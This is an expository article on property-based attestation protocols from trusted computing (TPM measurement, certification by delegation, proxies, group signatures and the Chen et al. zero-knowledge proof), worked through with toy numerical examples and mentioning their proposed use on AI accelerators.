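# Property-based attestation: protocols from trusted computing and their use on AI accelerators

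## What problem was property-based attestation meant to solve?

Property-based attestation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a computer prove to a remote party that it has a stated property, such as "debug access is off", without reporting exactly which software it runs. The idea dates from 2004, when *Property Attestation*, by Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, proposed one version, and *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, by Sadeghi and Stüble at Ruhr University Bochum, proposed several more. Both groups were designing for PCs with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that records the software a machine has loaded and signs reports of it.

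An attestation is a signed report of a device's state, which the device (the prover) sends to a remote party (the verifier). Before 2004, TPMs could attest only by reporting the machine's exact software, a method its critics named binary attestation. Property-based attestation keeps the TPM and most of the procedure but changes what the verifier sees.

### How binary attestation works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of software or settings, taken before the machine runs it.

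The TPM keeps measurements in registers called Platform Configuration Registers. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, a guide to attesting routers and switches that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in December 2024, put their number at between eight and twenty-four per chip, each big enough for one hash. No software can write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the chip joins the old contents to the new input, hashes the two together and stores the result:

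new value = H(old value ‖ input)

When a PC starts, a small block of code that everyone has to trust measures the firmware and extends a register with the result before letting the firmware run. The firmware does the same to the boot loader, and the boot loader to the operating system kernel. Each measurement is recorded before the stage runs, so a malicious stage cannot keep its own measurement out of the register. It also cannot restore the register to an earlier value without restarting the machine, which repeats the whole sequence.

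As a toy example, suppose the hash is new = (37 × old + input) mod 1000, which is insecure but easy to follow, and all three stages share one register that starts at 0. Real PCs spread the stages over several registers. If the boot loader's maker corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, the boot loader's measurement changes from 905 to 318, while the firmware and kernel stay the same.

| Stage | Measurement before the patch | Register before the patch | Measurement after the patch | Register after the patch |
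|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 905 | 149 | 318 | 562 |
| Kernel | 230 | 743 | 230 | 24 |

The final value changes from 743 to 24, and no one can tell from 24 that the change was harmless. The final value also depends on the order of the measurements, so swapping the last two of the original three would give 443.

To check the machine, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The host (the ordinary computer around the chip) forwards the signed report, along with a log that lists every measurement in order. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report contains its nonce, which prevents the host from replaying an old report. It then recomputes the register values from the log and checks that they match the signed ones. The log needs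 no signature of its own because an altered log would produce different values. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects from software it approves of.

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, a 2006 paper by Chen, Landfermann and colleagues from HP Laboratories and Bochum, represents the platform's configuration as cs = (PCR0, …, PCRn), the full set of register values after start-up. In binary attestation, the verifier learns cs.

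As Poritz and colleagues point out, the TPM only guarantees that bad software leaves a trace; it does not stop the software from running. The start-up measurements also don't cover what happens to a program in memory afterwards. Sadeghi and Stüble note that the whole scheme assumes nobody can overwrite the loaded state, but they thought the operating systems of their day were too easy to manipulate for that assumption to hold. A property-based protocol that starts from the same measurements has both limits.

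The procedure has changed little since. The chip's specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library* from the industry consortium Trusted Computing Group, reached version 185 in March 2026. The main relevant change is the hash function. TPMs of the 2004 generation used SHA-1, and researchers have since found ways to produce two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. Fedorkow and colleagues advise using TPM 2.0 chips, which can sign reports made with SHA-256.

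### What the critics objected to

The attestation report reveals too much. Anyone who receives or intercepts it gets an exact list of the machine's software, and an attacker can look up known vulnerabilities in those versions instead of probing for them. Poritz and colleagues also objected on privacy grounds that a detailed list of installed software can identify a machine, even though the TPM's designers had worked to let the chip sign anonymously. Fedorkow and colleagues still suggest that administrators may want to keep attestation records confidential because they could help attackers.

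A verifier that sees the exact configuration can also reject it for reasons unrelated to security. Sadeghi and Stüble imagined film or music distributors and large operating-system vendors agreeing to serve only mainstream platforms, which would shut out Linux or OpenOffice however secure they were. They conceded that most complaints about trusted computing were speculative, but argued that such exclusion already happened, since many banks supplied software for only one operating system, and that signed reports would make it harder to avoid. Users can get around some restrictions by having their browser report a false name, but this would not work with attestation because a host cannot forge the TPM's signature.

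The number of possible configurations is also a problem. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, observed that users may apply any subset of a program's patches, in any order, so the number of possible binaries grows exponentially. Ten independent patches give 2^10 = 1,024 versions of one program even if order makes no difference, and three such programs give more than a billion combinations. A verifier that checks the log's entries one by one needs only 3 × 1,024 reference values, not 1,024^3. But it still needs all of them, from every vendor, on the day each patch comes out. Users may put off installing a security patch because the verifier has not approved it yet.

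Patches cause a related problem with sealing, a TPM function that encrypts data so that the chip releases it only under a chosen configuration. After an update, the configuration no longer matches, so the owner's data stays locked. Sadeghi and Stüble also feared that a vendor could use sealing to keep rival programs from opening documents made with its software.

The most fundamental objection is that a hash only identifies a program, while the verifier wants to know how the remote machine will behave. Haldar and colleagues note that inferring behaviour from identity rests on trust in the vendor, not on verification. This objection remains the most relevant of them all. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) repeats it for trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor that are isolated from the rest of the machine and can attest to the code they run. If the source code is public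 and anyone can rebuild the identical binary from it, the verifier can at least compute the reference value and read the code it represents. If the code is proprietary, the vendor supplies only a hash, and the verifier can confirm only that something with that hash is running.

These faults matter most when the prover and verifier are different parties with different interests. Poritz and colleagues thought binary attestation practical for a company checking its own machines, which run a few known configurations that needn't be kept secret from the company. Operators of AI accelerators now face the same problem when they must satisfy an outside overseer without disclosing their exact firmware. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) proposed property-based attestation for such chips.

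### Properties, parties and requirements

Sadeghi and Stüble informally define a property as a quantity that describes an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to requirements such as security requirements. Their examples include strict separation between processes and built-in measures that conform to privacy law. A configuration may have many properties and may share any of them with many other configurations. Sadeghi and Stüble leave out of scope how to evaluate whether a platform has a given property.

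This looseness does little harm to the cryptography. A protocol treats a property as a label for a set of configurations that somebody has accepted as having it. Once that set exists, "conforms to privacy law" is as easy to prove as "debug access is off", although establishing that a configuration conforms to privacy law is much harder.

The prover consists of the TPM and its host. Everyone trusts the TPM. The verifier does not trust the host, although every message to and from the TPM passes through it. The platform's owner, on the other hand, has to trust at least part of the host, because it knows cs and could simply send it to the verifier. In most designs a third party, the certifier, vouches that particular configurations have particular properties, and both sides have to trust its judgement. (The early papers often call the prover the attestor and the verifier the challenger.)

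Sadeghi and Stüble set eight requirements for an ideal mechanism:

1. Security: the mechanism attests only certified configurations.
2. Accountability: the other parties can detect misconduct by the certifier, even though they trust it.
3. Revocability: the certifier can withdraw particular TPM versions or implementations, for example after somebody has broken one.
4. Non-discrimination: verifiers can neither favour selected configurations nor learn which one a platform has.
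5. Unlinkability: verifiers cannot tell that two attestations came from the same platform.
6. Availability: sealed data stays accessible after a change of configuration that preserves the properties.
7. Privacy: users control which property their platform attests.
8. Reduced complexity: any extension to the TPM is simple enough to stay cheap.

Some of these requirements conflict. Withdrawing a broken TPM requires recognising it, which is difficult if nobody may link its reports. Non-discrimination also applies only to the verifier, so a small software maker that cannot get its product certified is still shut out, by the certifier rather than the verifier.

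Ideally, a mechanism would determine a platform's properties by itself. Sadeghi and Stüble considered this difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and noted that content providers could not even formally specify what they wanted. Chen and colleagues later divided the practical options into three types. Under code control, a trusted component makes the running software behave as required, and the platform attests to that component and the policy it enforces; their example is SELinux, a security layer for Linux that restricts what programs may do. Under code analysis, a trusted component examines the program itself, as Haldar and colleagues did with a trusted virtual machine. Under delegation, the prover uses a signed statement, called a property certificate, to show that a certifier has already approved its configuration.

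Chen and colleagues chose delegation, as Sadeghi and Stüble had in their practical designs. The legal scholar Bechtold judged in a January 2005 comment, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, that their proposal looked easier to implement than code analysis and would suit a wider range of applications. Control and analysis also leave part of the old problem in place, since the component doing the controlling or analysing still has to identify itself by its hash.

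### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Delegation alone does not hide cs, because the verifier can read it from both the TPM report and the property certificate if the prover shows them. To keep cs secret, the prover needs a way to commit to it without revealing it and to prove statements about the committed value.

A commitment does the fixing. It works like a sealed envelope: the verifier cannot see the number inside, and the prover cannot change it after handing the envelope over. A plain hash of cs would make a poor envelope, because a verifier with a list of known configurations could hash each one and look for a match. The protocols use a scheme from 1991 by Pedersen, in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, which mixes in a random number r:

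C = g^cs · h^r mod P

Here P is a large prime and Q is a smaller prime that divides P − 1. The numbers g and h each generate the same group of Q numbers under multiplication mod P. The number cs, which is smaller than Q, represents the configuration, and the committing party draws r at random from 0 to Q − 1. The committing party must not know the exponent a for which g = h^a. Chen and colleagues use a P of 1,632 bits and a cs of 160 bits.

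The commitment hides cs because any other configuration could have produced the same C. Substituting h^a for g gives C = h^(a·cs + r). For any other value cs′, exactly one r′ gives the same C: r′ = r + a·(cs − cs′) mod Q. All values of r are equally likely, so nobody can learn anything about cs from C, even with unlimited computing power.

The commitment C is binding because a prover who could open it in two ways could compute a. If g^cs · h^r = g^cs′ · h^r′, then a = (r′ − r)/(cs − cs′) mod Q. Finding a from g and h is the discrete logarithm problem, so C is binding only as long as the prover cannot feasibly solve that problem.

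For example, if P = 23, Q = 11, h = 2 and g = 9, then a = 5. With cs = 3 and r = 4, the commitment is 9^3 · 2^4 mod 23 = 3. A prover who knew a could also open it as cs′ = 7 with r′ = 6, because 9^7 · 2^6 mod 23 = 3. Anyone can find a by trial in a group this small, so real systems need a large P.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest one that is useful here shows that the prover knows some cs and r that open C:

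1. The prover picks random numbers s and t and sends T = g^s · h^t mod P.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge e between 0 and Q − 1.
3. The prover sends u = s + e·cs and v = t + e·r, both mod Q.
4. The verifier accepts if g^u · h^v = T · C^e mod P.

In the small group, s = 2 and t = 7 give T = 18. If the challenge is 6, the answers are u = 9 and v = 9, and both sides of the check equal 12.

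A prover who does not know the secret can prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but the chance that the verifier picks that challenge is 1 in Q. Anyone able to answer two different challenges e and e′ for the same T, with u and u′, could compute cs = (u − u′)/(e − e′) mod Q, and so must already have known cs. The verifier learns nothing from the exchange that it could not have produced alone, because it could pick e, u and v at random and then solve the last equation for T. This argument assumes that the verifier chooses its challenges at random. Chen and colleagues remove the interaction by computing the challenge as a hash of the prover's first message, the nonces and other values, which turns the proof into a kind of signature.

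A host's ability to open C proves little, since a dishonest host can commit to any number. The verifier needs proof that a genuine TPM attested to C and that the committed number represents a configuration with the required property. Sadeghi and Stüble noted in 2004 that general results in cryptography already guaranteed that zero-knowledge proofs exist for statements of this kind. They pointed to the techniques behind the TPM's anonymous signatures as a way to make such a proof efficient enough to use.

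## How does a third party certify that a configuration has a property?

Under delegation, the certifier evaluates a configuration cs before any attestation takes place. If it decides that cs has a property P, it signs the pair (cs, P). The signed pair is the property certificate, and anyone who has the certifier's public key can check it. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, the certifier publishes its certificates and then stays offline. Platforms download the certificates that apply to them, so the certifier takes no part in later attestations and does not learn who attests to whom.

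### One certificate from evaluation to use

Take the toy PC described above, whose register holds 743 after start-up, and suppose a verifier wants to know that debug access is off.

1. The vendor gives the certifier the firmware, boot loader and kernel. The certifier examines them and concludes that debug access is off and that nothing in the software can turn it on.
2. The certifier works out that these three programs produce the register value 743, and signs the pair (743, "debug access is off").
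3. The PC's owner downloads the certificate.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and names the property it wants.
5. The TPM signs the nonce together with the value 743.
6. Some component checks both signatures, confirms that the TPM's report and the certificate contain the same value, and gives the verifier the answer.

If the verifier carries out step 6 itself, it no longer needs its own list of reference values, but it still sees 743. The configuration stays hidden from the verifier only if something else that both sides trust carries out step 6, or if a cryptographic proof replaces that step.

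When the vendor corrects the spelling mistake in the boot loader, the register value becomes 24 and the old certificate no longer applies. The certifier has to sign a new one, but the verifier doesn't have to do anything. A few certifiers keep up with patches so that every verifier doesn't have to, but this can still be a lot of work. If each certificate covered a whole configuration, the three heavily patched programs in the earlier example would need more than a billion certificates.

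Poritz and colleagues also let certificates cover single components, which reduces the number of certificates to 3,072. Whoever checks component certificates needs the measurement log, because the register value does not show which components went into it. The checker also needs a rule for combining properties, because a kernel that leaves debug access off is little use if the firmware can turn it back on. For the same reason, Poritz and colleagues would not attest to any high-level property unless the platform measures everything it runs, including the applications.

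The certifier could be a manufacturer vouching for its own products, an evaluation body, or a company approving software for its own machines. In the last case the property can be as simple as "approved by IT department", an example from *Property-Based TPM Virtualization* (Sadeghi, Stüble and Winandy, 2008). A valid signature does not show that the certifier deserves trust. Chen and colleagues note that certifiers, following common practice, would be liable only for intentional misbehaviour and not for weaknesses they had failed to detect.

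### Property profiles

If every verifier defined its own properties, certifiers would have to start a new evaluation for each verifier. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that the parties agree on property profiles, which are named sets of requirements. Content providers could define a profile for protecting content, and users one for protecting privacy. A government authority acting as certifier could also check configurations against privacy law. With ten profiles, a certifier would evaluate each configuration at most ten times, however many verifiers there were.

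The model for these profiles is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Modeling Trusted Computing Support in a Protection Profile* (Löhr, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) explains how it works. A protection profile lists the security requirements for a class of products without prescribing an implementation. A vendor can claim that its product conforms to the profile, and an evaluator checks the claim. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how demanding that check was. Poritz and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a SUSE Linux machine could prove a property of this kind, namely that its operating system had reached EAL2+ for a profile on access control.

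Löhr and colleagues, including Sadeghi and Stüble, later wrote a real protection profile for security kernels, the small cores of operating systems that keep programs in separate compartments. A conforming kernel must control communication between compartments, start up in a way that others can verify, and withhold stored data from a modified system. It must also be able to open secure channels on which each end can check the other's integrity. The German Federal Office for Information Security certified the profile at EAL5. That certificate covers only the profile, so each kernel still needs its own evaluation.

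Löhr and colleagues say that one of their most challenging tasks was to give the profile few enough requirements to admit many different products, but enough to exclude trivial ones that lacked the intended security. The profile leaves the hardware out of the evaluation and assumes that it has no backdoors. It also assumes that administrators do not misuse their privileges. A property certificate based on the profile would rest on the same assumptions, which a verifier who sees only the profile's name could easily overlook.

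### Where to match the report with the certificate

Matching a TPM report with a certificate translates a configuration into a property. Sadeghi and Stüble's most direct proposal was to build this translation into the TPM. The host would give the TPM the property P that the verifier wants, the public key of a certifier the verifier accepts, the property certificate and the verifier's nonce r. The TPM would check the certifier's signature, check that the certificate is for P, and compare the configuration in the certificate with its registers. If everything matched, it would sign (P, r), so the verifier would learn P but not the configuration.

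This adds no new party to trust, since everyone already trusts the TPM. The TPM could also seal data to a property, so that a harmless update would not lock the owner out of the data. However, the TPM would be more complicated and expensive. Sadeghi and Stüble thought the added complexity was acceptable, given how complex the TPM's anonymous signatures already were.

An online service can do the same job for existing TPMs. It receives the ordinary report, looks up the certificate and sends the verifier the property that the platform has. But the service has to be available for every attestation, and every platform that uses it reveals its exact configuration to it. Concern about the service's performance led Sadeghi and Stüble to consider doing the translation on the platform.

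*Policy-Sealed Data* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2012) later reduced the load with Excalibur, a system in which a central monitor checks a cloud provider's machines on behalf of its customers. Each machine contacts the monitor once after it starts. The monitor compares the machine's TPM report with certificates and sends back a decryption key that embeds the machine's attributes, such as its virtualization software and the country it is in. A customer encrypts data under a policy, for example "located in Germany and running CloudVisor", and only machines whose keys satisfy the policy can decrypt it. The monitor takes no part in encrypting or decrypting the data. In simulations, one server needed about 15 seconds to check 10,000 machines that had all restarted at once.

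Excalibur's customers attest only the monitor, so they learn exactly what software it runs but not what the other machines run. A TPM takes about a second to produce a report, which would limit the monitor to roughly one customer per second. Excalibur therefore combines many customers' nonces into a single signed report. Its certificates can also cover the country a machine is in, which a hash of its software does not reveal. A certifier checks the location and binds it to the key that identifies the machine's TPM.

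*CloudMonatt* (Zhang and Lee, 2015) moved further away from certified hashes. A cloud customer names a virtual machine and a property, and an attestation server collects measurements from the virtual machine's host computer, interprets them, and signs a certificate for the result. The measurements can include processor performance counters, so the server can detect problems that start-up hashes do not show, such as a neighbouring virtual machine taking resources that the customer has paid for. The cloud's computers need an extra hardware module, and each certificate describes one period of operation rather than a configuration. Zhang and Lee noted that specifying and interpreting properties were still open problems, which they addressed with worked examples for particular properties.

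### Translation on the platform itself

Sadeghi and Stüble's trusted attestation service is a program on the prover's own machine that does the translation. The verifier has no reason to trust an arbitrary program there, so the service first has to obtain a certified signing key:

1. The TPM measures the security kernel and the service as they start.
2. The service proves the platform's configuration to the certifier by ordinary binary attestation.
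3. It creates a key pair and sends the certifier the public key, along with the key that identifies the TPM.
4. The certifier checks the configuration, signs the service's public key, and seals the resulting certificate so that only this TPM, in this configuration, can release it.

From then on, a verifier sends a nonce, the property it requires and a list of certifiers it accepts. The service looks for a suitable property certificate for the current configuration and, if it has one, signs the nonce. The property certificate must stay on the platform because it contains cs. The certifier cannot be entirely offline in this design because every platform must complete the set-up with it.

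The service is only as trustworthy as the operating system beneath it. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore assumed that it runs on a small security kernel that isolates it from other programs, rather than on an ordinary system where an administrator could bypass any protection. Even then, software is easier to attack than a TPM, for example by listening to the connection between processor and memory.

The 2008 design by Sadeghi and colleagues puts the translation into a virtual TPM, a program that gives a virtual machine its own substitute for the chip. When the virtual machine measures a program, the virtual TPM looks for a property certificate that matches the hash. If it finds a valid one, it extends a register with the certifier's public key instead of the hash; otherwise, it uses zero. In the toy example, boot loaders 905 and 318 would then produce the same register value if the same certifier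 had approved both. The key alone identifies the property only if the certifier uses a different key for each one. The paper mentions recording a code for the property instead.

### The verification proxy

The design by Poritz and colleagues at IBM puts a verification proxy between the platform and the verifier. The proxy acts as a verifier of binary attestation when it deals with the platform, and as a platform that attests to properties when it deals with the verifier.

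The verifier sends the proxy a 160-bit nonce, the public key of the platform's TPM and a trust policy listing the certifiers the verifier accepts. The proxy forwards the nonce to the platform over an authenticated channel. If the platform recognises the proxy as one it trusts, it returns the TPM's report and the measurement log over a confidential channel. The proxy reconstructs the configuration, looks up certificates from the accepted certifiers and sends the verifier a signed list of the platform's properties. The verifier does not have to reveal which of these properties it needs. A narrow trust policy can still expose details of the platform's configuration. If the verifier accepts only one software vendor as certifier, a positive answer reveals that all the platform's software comes from that vendor. Poritz and colleagues suggest that a platform could refuse to answer such requests.

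The proxy can run on a separate machine with its own TPM. It then attests its own software by binary attestation, which is practical because only a few approved proxy configurations need to exist. A company could use its firewall as the proxy to hide the details of its employees' computers from outsiders.

Alternatively, the proxy can run on the platform it checks. A microkernel, a very small operating-system core, keeps the proxy and the rest of the software in separate compartments, each with a virtual TPM. The verifier sees the exact configuration of only the proxy's compartment. This design is close to Sadeghi and Stüble's attestation service and, like it, depends on the isolation between compartments.

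### Group signatures

In a group signature scheme, each member has a private key, and one public key verifies every member's signature. The verifier cannot tell which member signed, although a designated party can find out. Sadeghi and Stüble used the public key to represent a property and gave each approved configuration its own private key.

The platform's owner asks the certifier for the key that belongs to cs and P. The certifier creates the key, seals it to cs and sends it to the platform. To attest, the platform unseals the key and uses it to sign the verifier's nonce. A PC with register value 743 and a patched PC with value 24 would use different private keys, but the same public key, the one for "debug access is off", would verify both signatures. The TPM releases the private key only if the platform's configuration matches cs, so nobody has to compare a report with a certificate.

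The main weakness is that the key could be copied after its release. With ordinary sealing, the operating system can read whatever the TPM decrypts, so the approved software has to protect the key. An attacker who copied it could produce valid signatures on any machine in any configuration. The certifier also has more power here than with plain certificates. It creates the private keys, so it could sign in a platform's place, and if it is also the designated party, it can identify the configuration behind any signature.

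In every variant in the table, the verifier must trust the certifier and the TPM. The third column lists what else it must trust.

| Variant | Who outside the platform sees the exact configuration | What else the verifier must trust | New hardware | How to withdraw a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended TPM | Nobody | Nothing | Yes | Expiry dates, or further TPM functions |
| Online service | The service | The service | No | The service stops accepting it |
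| Attestation service on the platform | The certifier, during set-up | The service and the security kernel | No | Expiry dates, or updates to the service |
| Proxy on a separate machine | The proxy | The proxy | No, but the proxy needs its own TPM | The proxy updates its stored certificates |
| Proxy on the platform | Nobody | The proxy and the microkernel | No | Updates to the proxy |
| Group signatures | The certifier, when it issues the key | The approved software that handles the key | Sadeghi and Stüble class it as a TPM extension, but their outline uses ordinary sealing | The certifier excludes the configuration's key |

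### Withdrawing a certificate

Suppose somebody discovers a bug in configuration 743 that lets an attacker turn on debug access. The certifier's signature on the old certificate still verifies. Normally a verifier could check the certificate against a list of withdrawn ones, but in these designs the verifier never sees the certificate. Sadeghi and Stüble concluded that the extended TPM would need extra functions so that verifiers could tell when a platform had used a withdrawn certificate.

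They called short validity periods a "simple but unsatisfying" solution. They did not explain why, but the difficulties are fairly clear. If certificates last 30 days, a configuration can still pass for up to 30 days after someone discovers its flaw. If they last one day, the certifier has to renew all of them daily. Signing 3,072 certificates a day is easy for a computer, but the certifier can no longer stay offline, and if it fails for a day, no sound platform can attest. Whatever checks the expiry date also needs a reliable clock, and a TPM could not rely on the host for the date.

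Withdrawing a certificate is easier when a separate service does the translation, because the service can stop accepting the certificate. Poritz and colleagues recommend that a proxy keep recent local copies of certificates for efficiency, so a withdrawal takes effect when the proxy next updates them. Withdrawal is less reliable when the translator runs on the platform, because its updates arrive through the host, and an owner who wanted a flawed version to keep passing could block them. Some group signature schemes let the certifier exclude one configuration's private key without replacing the others, which disqualifies every platform in that configuration.

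The problem is harder in Excalibur because its machines hold decryption keys. A compromised key can decrypt all data whose policy it satisfies. Santos and colleagues therefore require re-encrypting the short key that protects each item of that data, but not the item itself.

The owner of a flawed platform has to install the patch without losing sealed data. *Secure Data Management in Trusted Computing* proposed an update manager for this, a trusted program that runs before the patch is installed. In the toy example, it would calculate that the new boot loader leads to 24, check a trusted party's certificate that 743 and 24 offer the same security properties, and reseal the data to 24. If the platform encrypts all its data under one sealed key, the manager has to reseal only that key. Withdrawing the certificate for 743 does not stop the TPM from unsealing data under 743, so the owner can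 still move the data to 24. Until then, an attacker who exploits the bug may also be able to access it.

Chen and colleagues handled withdrawn configurations without using expiry dates or an online service. Either the certifier publishes a list of these configurations or the prover and verifier agree on one, and the platform then proves in zero knowledge that its hidden configuration is not on the list.

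## How can a platform prove it holds a certificate without showing it?

The protocol that Chen and colleagues published in 2006 replaces the comparison between the TPM's report and the property certificate with a cryptographic proof. The TPM signs a commitment to the configuration cs instead of cs itself. The host then disguises the certificate and proves that the commitment contains the number the certifier signed. The verifier learns that the platform has the property, and no proxy or online service has to see cs.

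Most parts of the property-based attestation protocol come from Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which lets TPMs sign anonymously. In DAA, a TPM proves that it holds a certificate on its secret key without showing the certificate or the key. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of proof for a certificate on a platform's configuration.

### The certificate

In principle, a prover can show that it has an ordinary digital signature on a value by writing the signature check as a circuit of logic gates and proving in zero knowledge that some input satisfies the circuit. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya considered this too inefficient to be practical in 2002, and in *A Signature Scheme with Efficient Protocols* they designed a signature that doesn't need a circuit. Its check is a single equation with the signed values in the exponents, so a prover can show that it has a signature with a proof much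 like the earlier one for commitments, which also concerns hidden exponents.

The certifier picks two large secret primes and publishes their product n, together with four random squares mod n, called R0, R1, S and Z. It gives each property a number ps. To certify that cs has the property ps, it picks a random prime e and a random number v, and computes the number A for which

Z = A^e · R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v mod n

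The certificate is (A, e, v). Making one requires the e-th root of Z/(R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v), and nobody knows a feasible way to compute such roots without the factors of n.

For example, let n = 77 = 7 · 11, R0 = 9, R1 = 16, S = 4 and Z = 58. To certify cs = 3 for ps = 2 with e = 17 and v = 140, the certifier needs the 17th root of 58/(9^3 · 16^2 · 4^140) mod 77. This quotient equals 37. The powers of 4 mod 77 repeat after 15 steps, and R0, R1 and Z are all powers of 4. Since 17 · 8 = 136 = 9 · 15 + 1, raising any of these powers to the 8th power undoes raising it to the 17th, so the certifier computes A = 37^8 = 53 mod 77. An outsider who could not factor n would not know that the powers repeat after 15 steps, and so could not find the exponent 8.

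The prime e has to be longer than any valid configuration. Given a certificate (A, e, v) for cs, anyone can compute (A · R0^−k, e, v), which satisfies the equation for cs + k·e, for any k. This is harmless as long as cs + k·e is too long to be a configuration. Chen and colleagues use 160 bits for cs and ps and 368 bits for e.

### The protocol step by step

The verifier names the property and sends a nonce Nv. The two sides also share the commitment parameters g, h, P and Q. The TPM then acts first:

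1. It picks a random r and computes the commitment C = g^cs · h^r mod P.
2. It picks a random number Nt of its own and signs C together with Nv, Nt and the commitment parameters.
3. It gives the host the signature, C, r and Nt.

TPMs on sale had no command for committing to their registers in this way. The chip never handles the certificate, and the host does the rest:

4. It picks a random w and computes Â = A · S^w mod n and v̂ = v − w·e.
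5. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows numbers cs, e, v̂ and r that satisfy both of these equations:
   - Z/R1^ps = Â^e · R0^cs · S^v̂ mod n
   - C = g^cs · h^r mod P
6. It sends the verifier Â, C, Nt, the TPM's signature and the proof.

Step 4 is necessary because certificates are public, and a verifier that saw A could look up the certificate and read cs. The masked version (Â, e, v̂) is still a valid certificate for the same cs, because the extra factor S^(w·e) in Â^e cancels against S^(−w·e) in S^v̂. In the example, w = 8 gives Â = 53 · 4^8 = 15 and v̂ = 140 − 136 = 4, and 15^17 · 9^3 · 16^2 · 4^4 is again 58 mod 77. A different w would give a different Â, so Â does not show which certificate the host started from. The host must still keep e secret, since e also identifies the certificate.

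Masking works only if the certifier generated its key correctly. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, points out that A must be a power of S, which requires R0, R1 and Z to be powers of S. Otherwise, Â could leak information about the certificate to someone who knows the factors of n. In DAA, the certificate issuer must prove that its key meets this condition. Chen and colleagues include no such proof and trust the certifier to follow the key-generation procedure.

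### The equality proof

Step 5 runs the proof of knowledge from the earlier commitment example twice, once for each equation, but uses the same random number and the same answer for cs both times. The challenge is called c here because e is now part of the certificate.

1. The host picks random numbers t_cs, t_e, t_v and t_r. It computes T1 = Â^t_e · R0^t_cs · S^t_v mod n and T2 = g^t_cs · h^t_r mod P.
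2. It computes the challenge c as a hash of the certifier's public key, the commitment parameters, ps, C, T1, T2, Nv and Nt.
3. It computes four answers: s_cs = t_cs + c·cs, s_e = t_e + c·(e − 2^367), s_v = t_v + c·v̂ and s_r = t_r + c·r.
4. It sends c and the four answers.

The host does not send T1 and T2, because the verifier can recompute them:

T1 = (Z/R1^ps)^−c · Â^(s_e + c·2^367) · R0^s_cs · S^s_v mod n

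T2 = C^−c · g^s_cs · h^s_r mod P

The verifier hashes these values with the other inputs and checks that the result is c. It also verifies the TPM's signature and checks that s_cs and s_e are not too long.

The earlier commitment C = 3 used P = 23, g = 9, h = 2, cs = 3 and r = 4. The random numbers t_cs = 5, t_e = 6, t_v = 8 and t_r = 7 give T1 = 36 and T2 = 12. Suppose the hash gives c = 2. In this example e has only five bits, so the host subtracts 2^4 from it instead of 2^367. The answers are s_cs = 11, s_e = 8, s_v = 16 and s_r = 15. The verifier uses s_cs = 11 in both formulas and gets back T1 = 36 and T2 = 12.

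The real random numbers have to be long. The host doesn't know the factors of n, so it doesn't know when powers mod n start to repeat and can't reduce its answers to a fixed range. Instead, it hides each value by adding a much longer random number. The product c·cs has up to 320 bits and the random number t_cs has 400. The 80 extra bits hide the product almost perfectly.

### What each check prevents

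Without the TPM's signature, a host could pass whatever software it was running. It could download a certificate for an approved configuration, make its own commitment to that configuration and complete the proof correctly. The nonce prevents replay, as it does in binary attestation.

The host must use the same answer, s_cs, in both equations, which stops a machine with a flawed configuration from passing. Suppose the machine's real configuration is 7. Its TPM signs a commitment to 7, and the host downloads the certificate for 3. If the host could prove the equations separately, it could truthfully show that its TPM attested to some configuration and that some configuration has the property. To give the same answer for both numbers, it would need t + 3c = t′ + 7c, so its random numbers t and t′ would have to differ by 4c. But c is a hash of values computed from t and t′, so the host has to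 choose both before it knows c. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^160.

The check on s_e stops a simple forgery with e = 1. The first root of a number is the number itself, so anyone could forge a certificate for any configuration by computing A = Z/(R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v). The certifier always picks e slightly above 2^367, and a short enough s_e shows that e is close to that value.

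The check on s_cs prevents a less obvious trick, which relies on the commitment depending only on cs mod Q. In the example, Q = 11, and the host with configuration 7 can use the method described above to turn the certificate for 3 into one for 3 + 8 · 17 = 139. Since 139 mod 11 = 7, the number 139 satisfies both equations. With real parameters, the host could always find such a number, but it would typically have about 770 bits. The answer s_cs would then have about 930 bits, and the verifier accepts at most 401. Chen and colleagues also require Q to have more than 402 bits, so that any two different numbers short enough to pass also differ mod Q.

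The platform's owner must not choose g and h, because a host that knows the exponent a in g = h^a could open the commitment to a different value. The TPM's signature covers g and h so that the host cannot substitute other numbers afterwards.

### How large the message is

Chen and colleagues set n to 2,048 bits and P to 1,632 bits. The sizes in the table are for a 403-bit Q, the smallest they allow, and an ordinary 2,048-bit RSA signature from the TPM. An answer can occasionally be one bit longer than shown.

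| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Masked certificate Â | 2,048 |
| TPM signature | 2,048 |
| TPM's random number Nt | 80 |
| Commitment C | 1,632 |
| Challenge c | 160 |
| Answer s_v | 2,737 |
| Answer s_cs | 400 |
| Answer s_e | 360 |
| Answer s_r | 643 |
| Total | 10,108 |

This comes to 1,264 bytes. An ordinary report with the same signature and 24 register values of 20 bytes each would take 736 bytes, plus the measurement log. The verifier needs a certificate for the TPM's own key in both cases. The 619-byte property certificate stays on the platform.

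A 160-bit cs has room for only one SHA-1 hash, so the platform has to hash its registers together before the TPM can commit to them. Longer hashes such as SHA-256 would need larger parameters.

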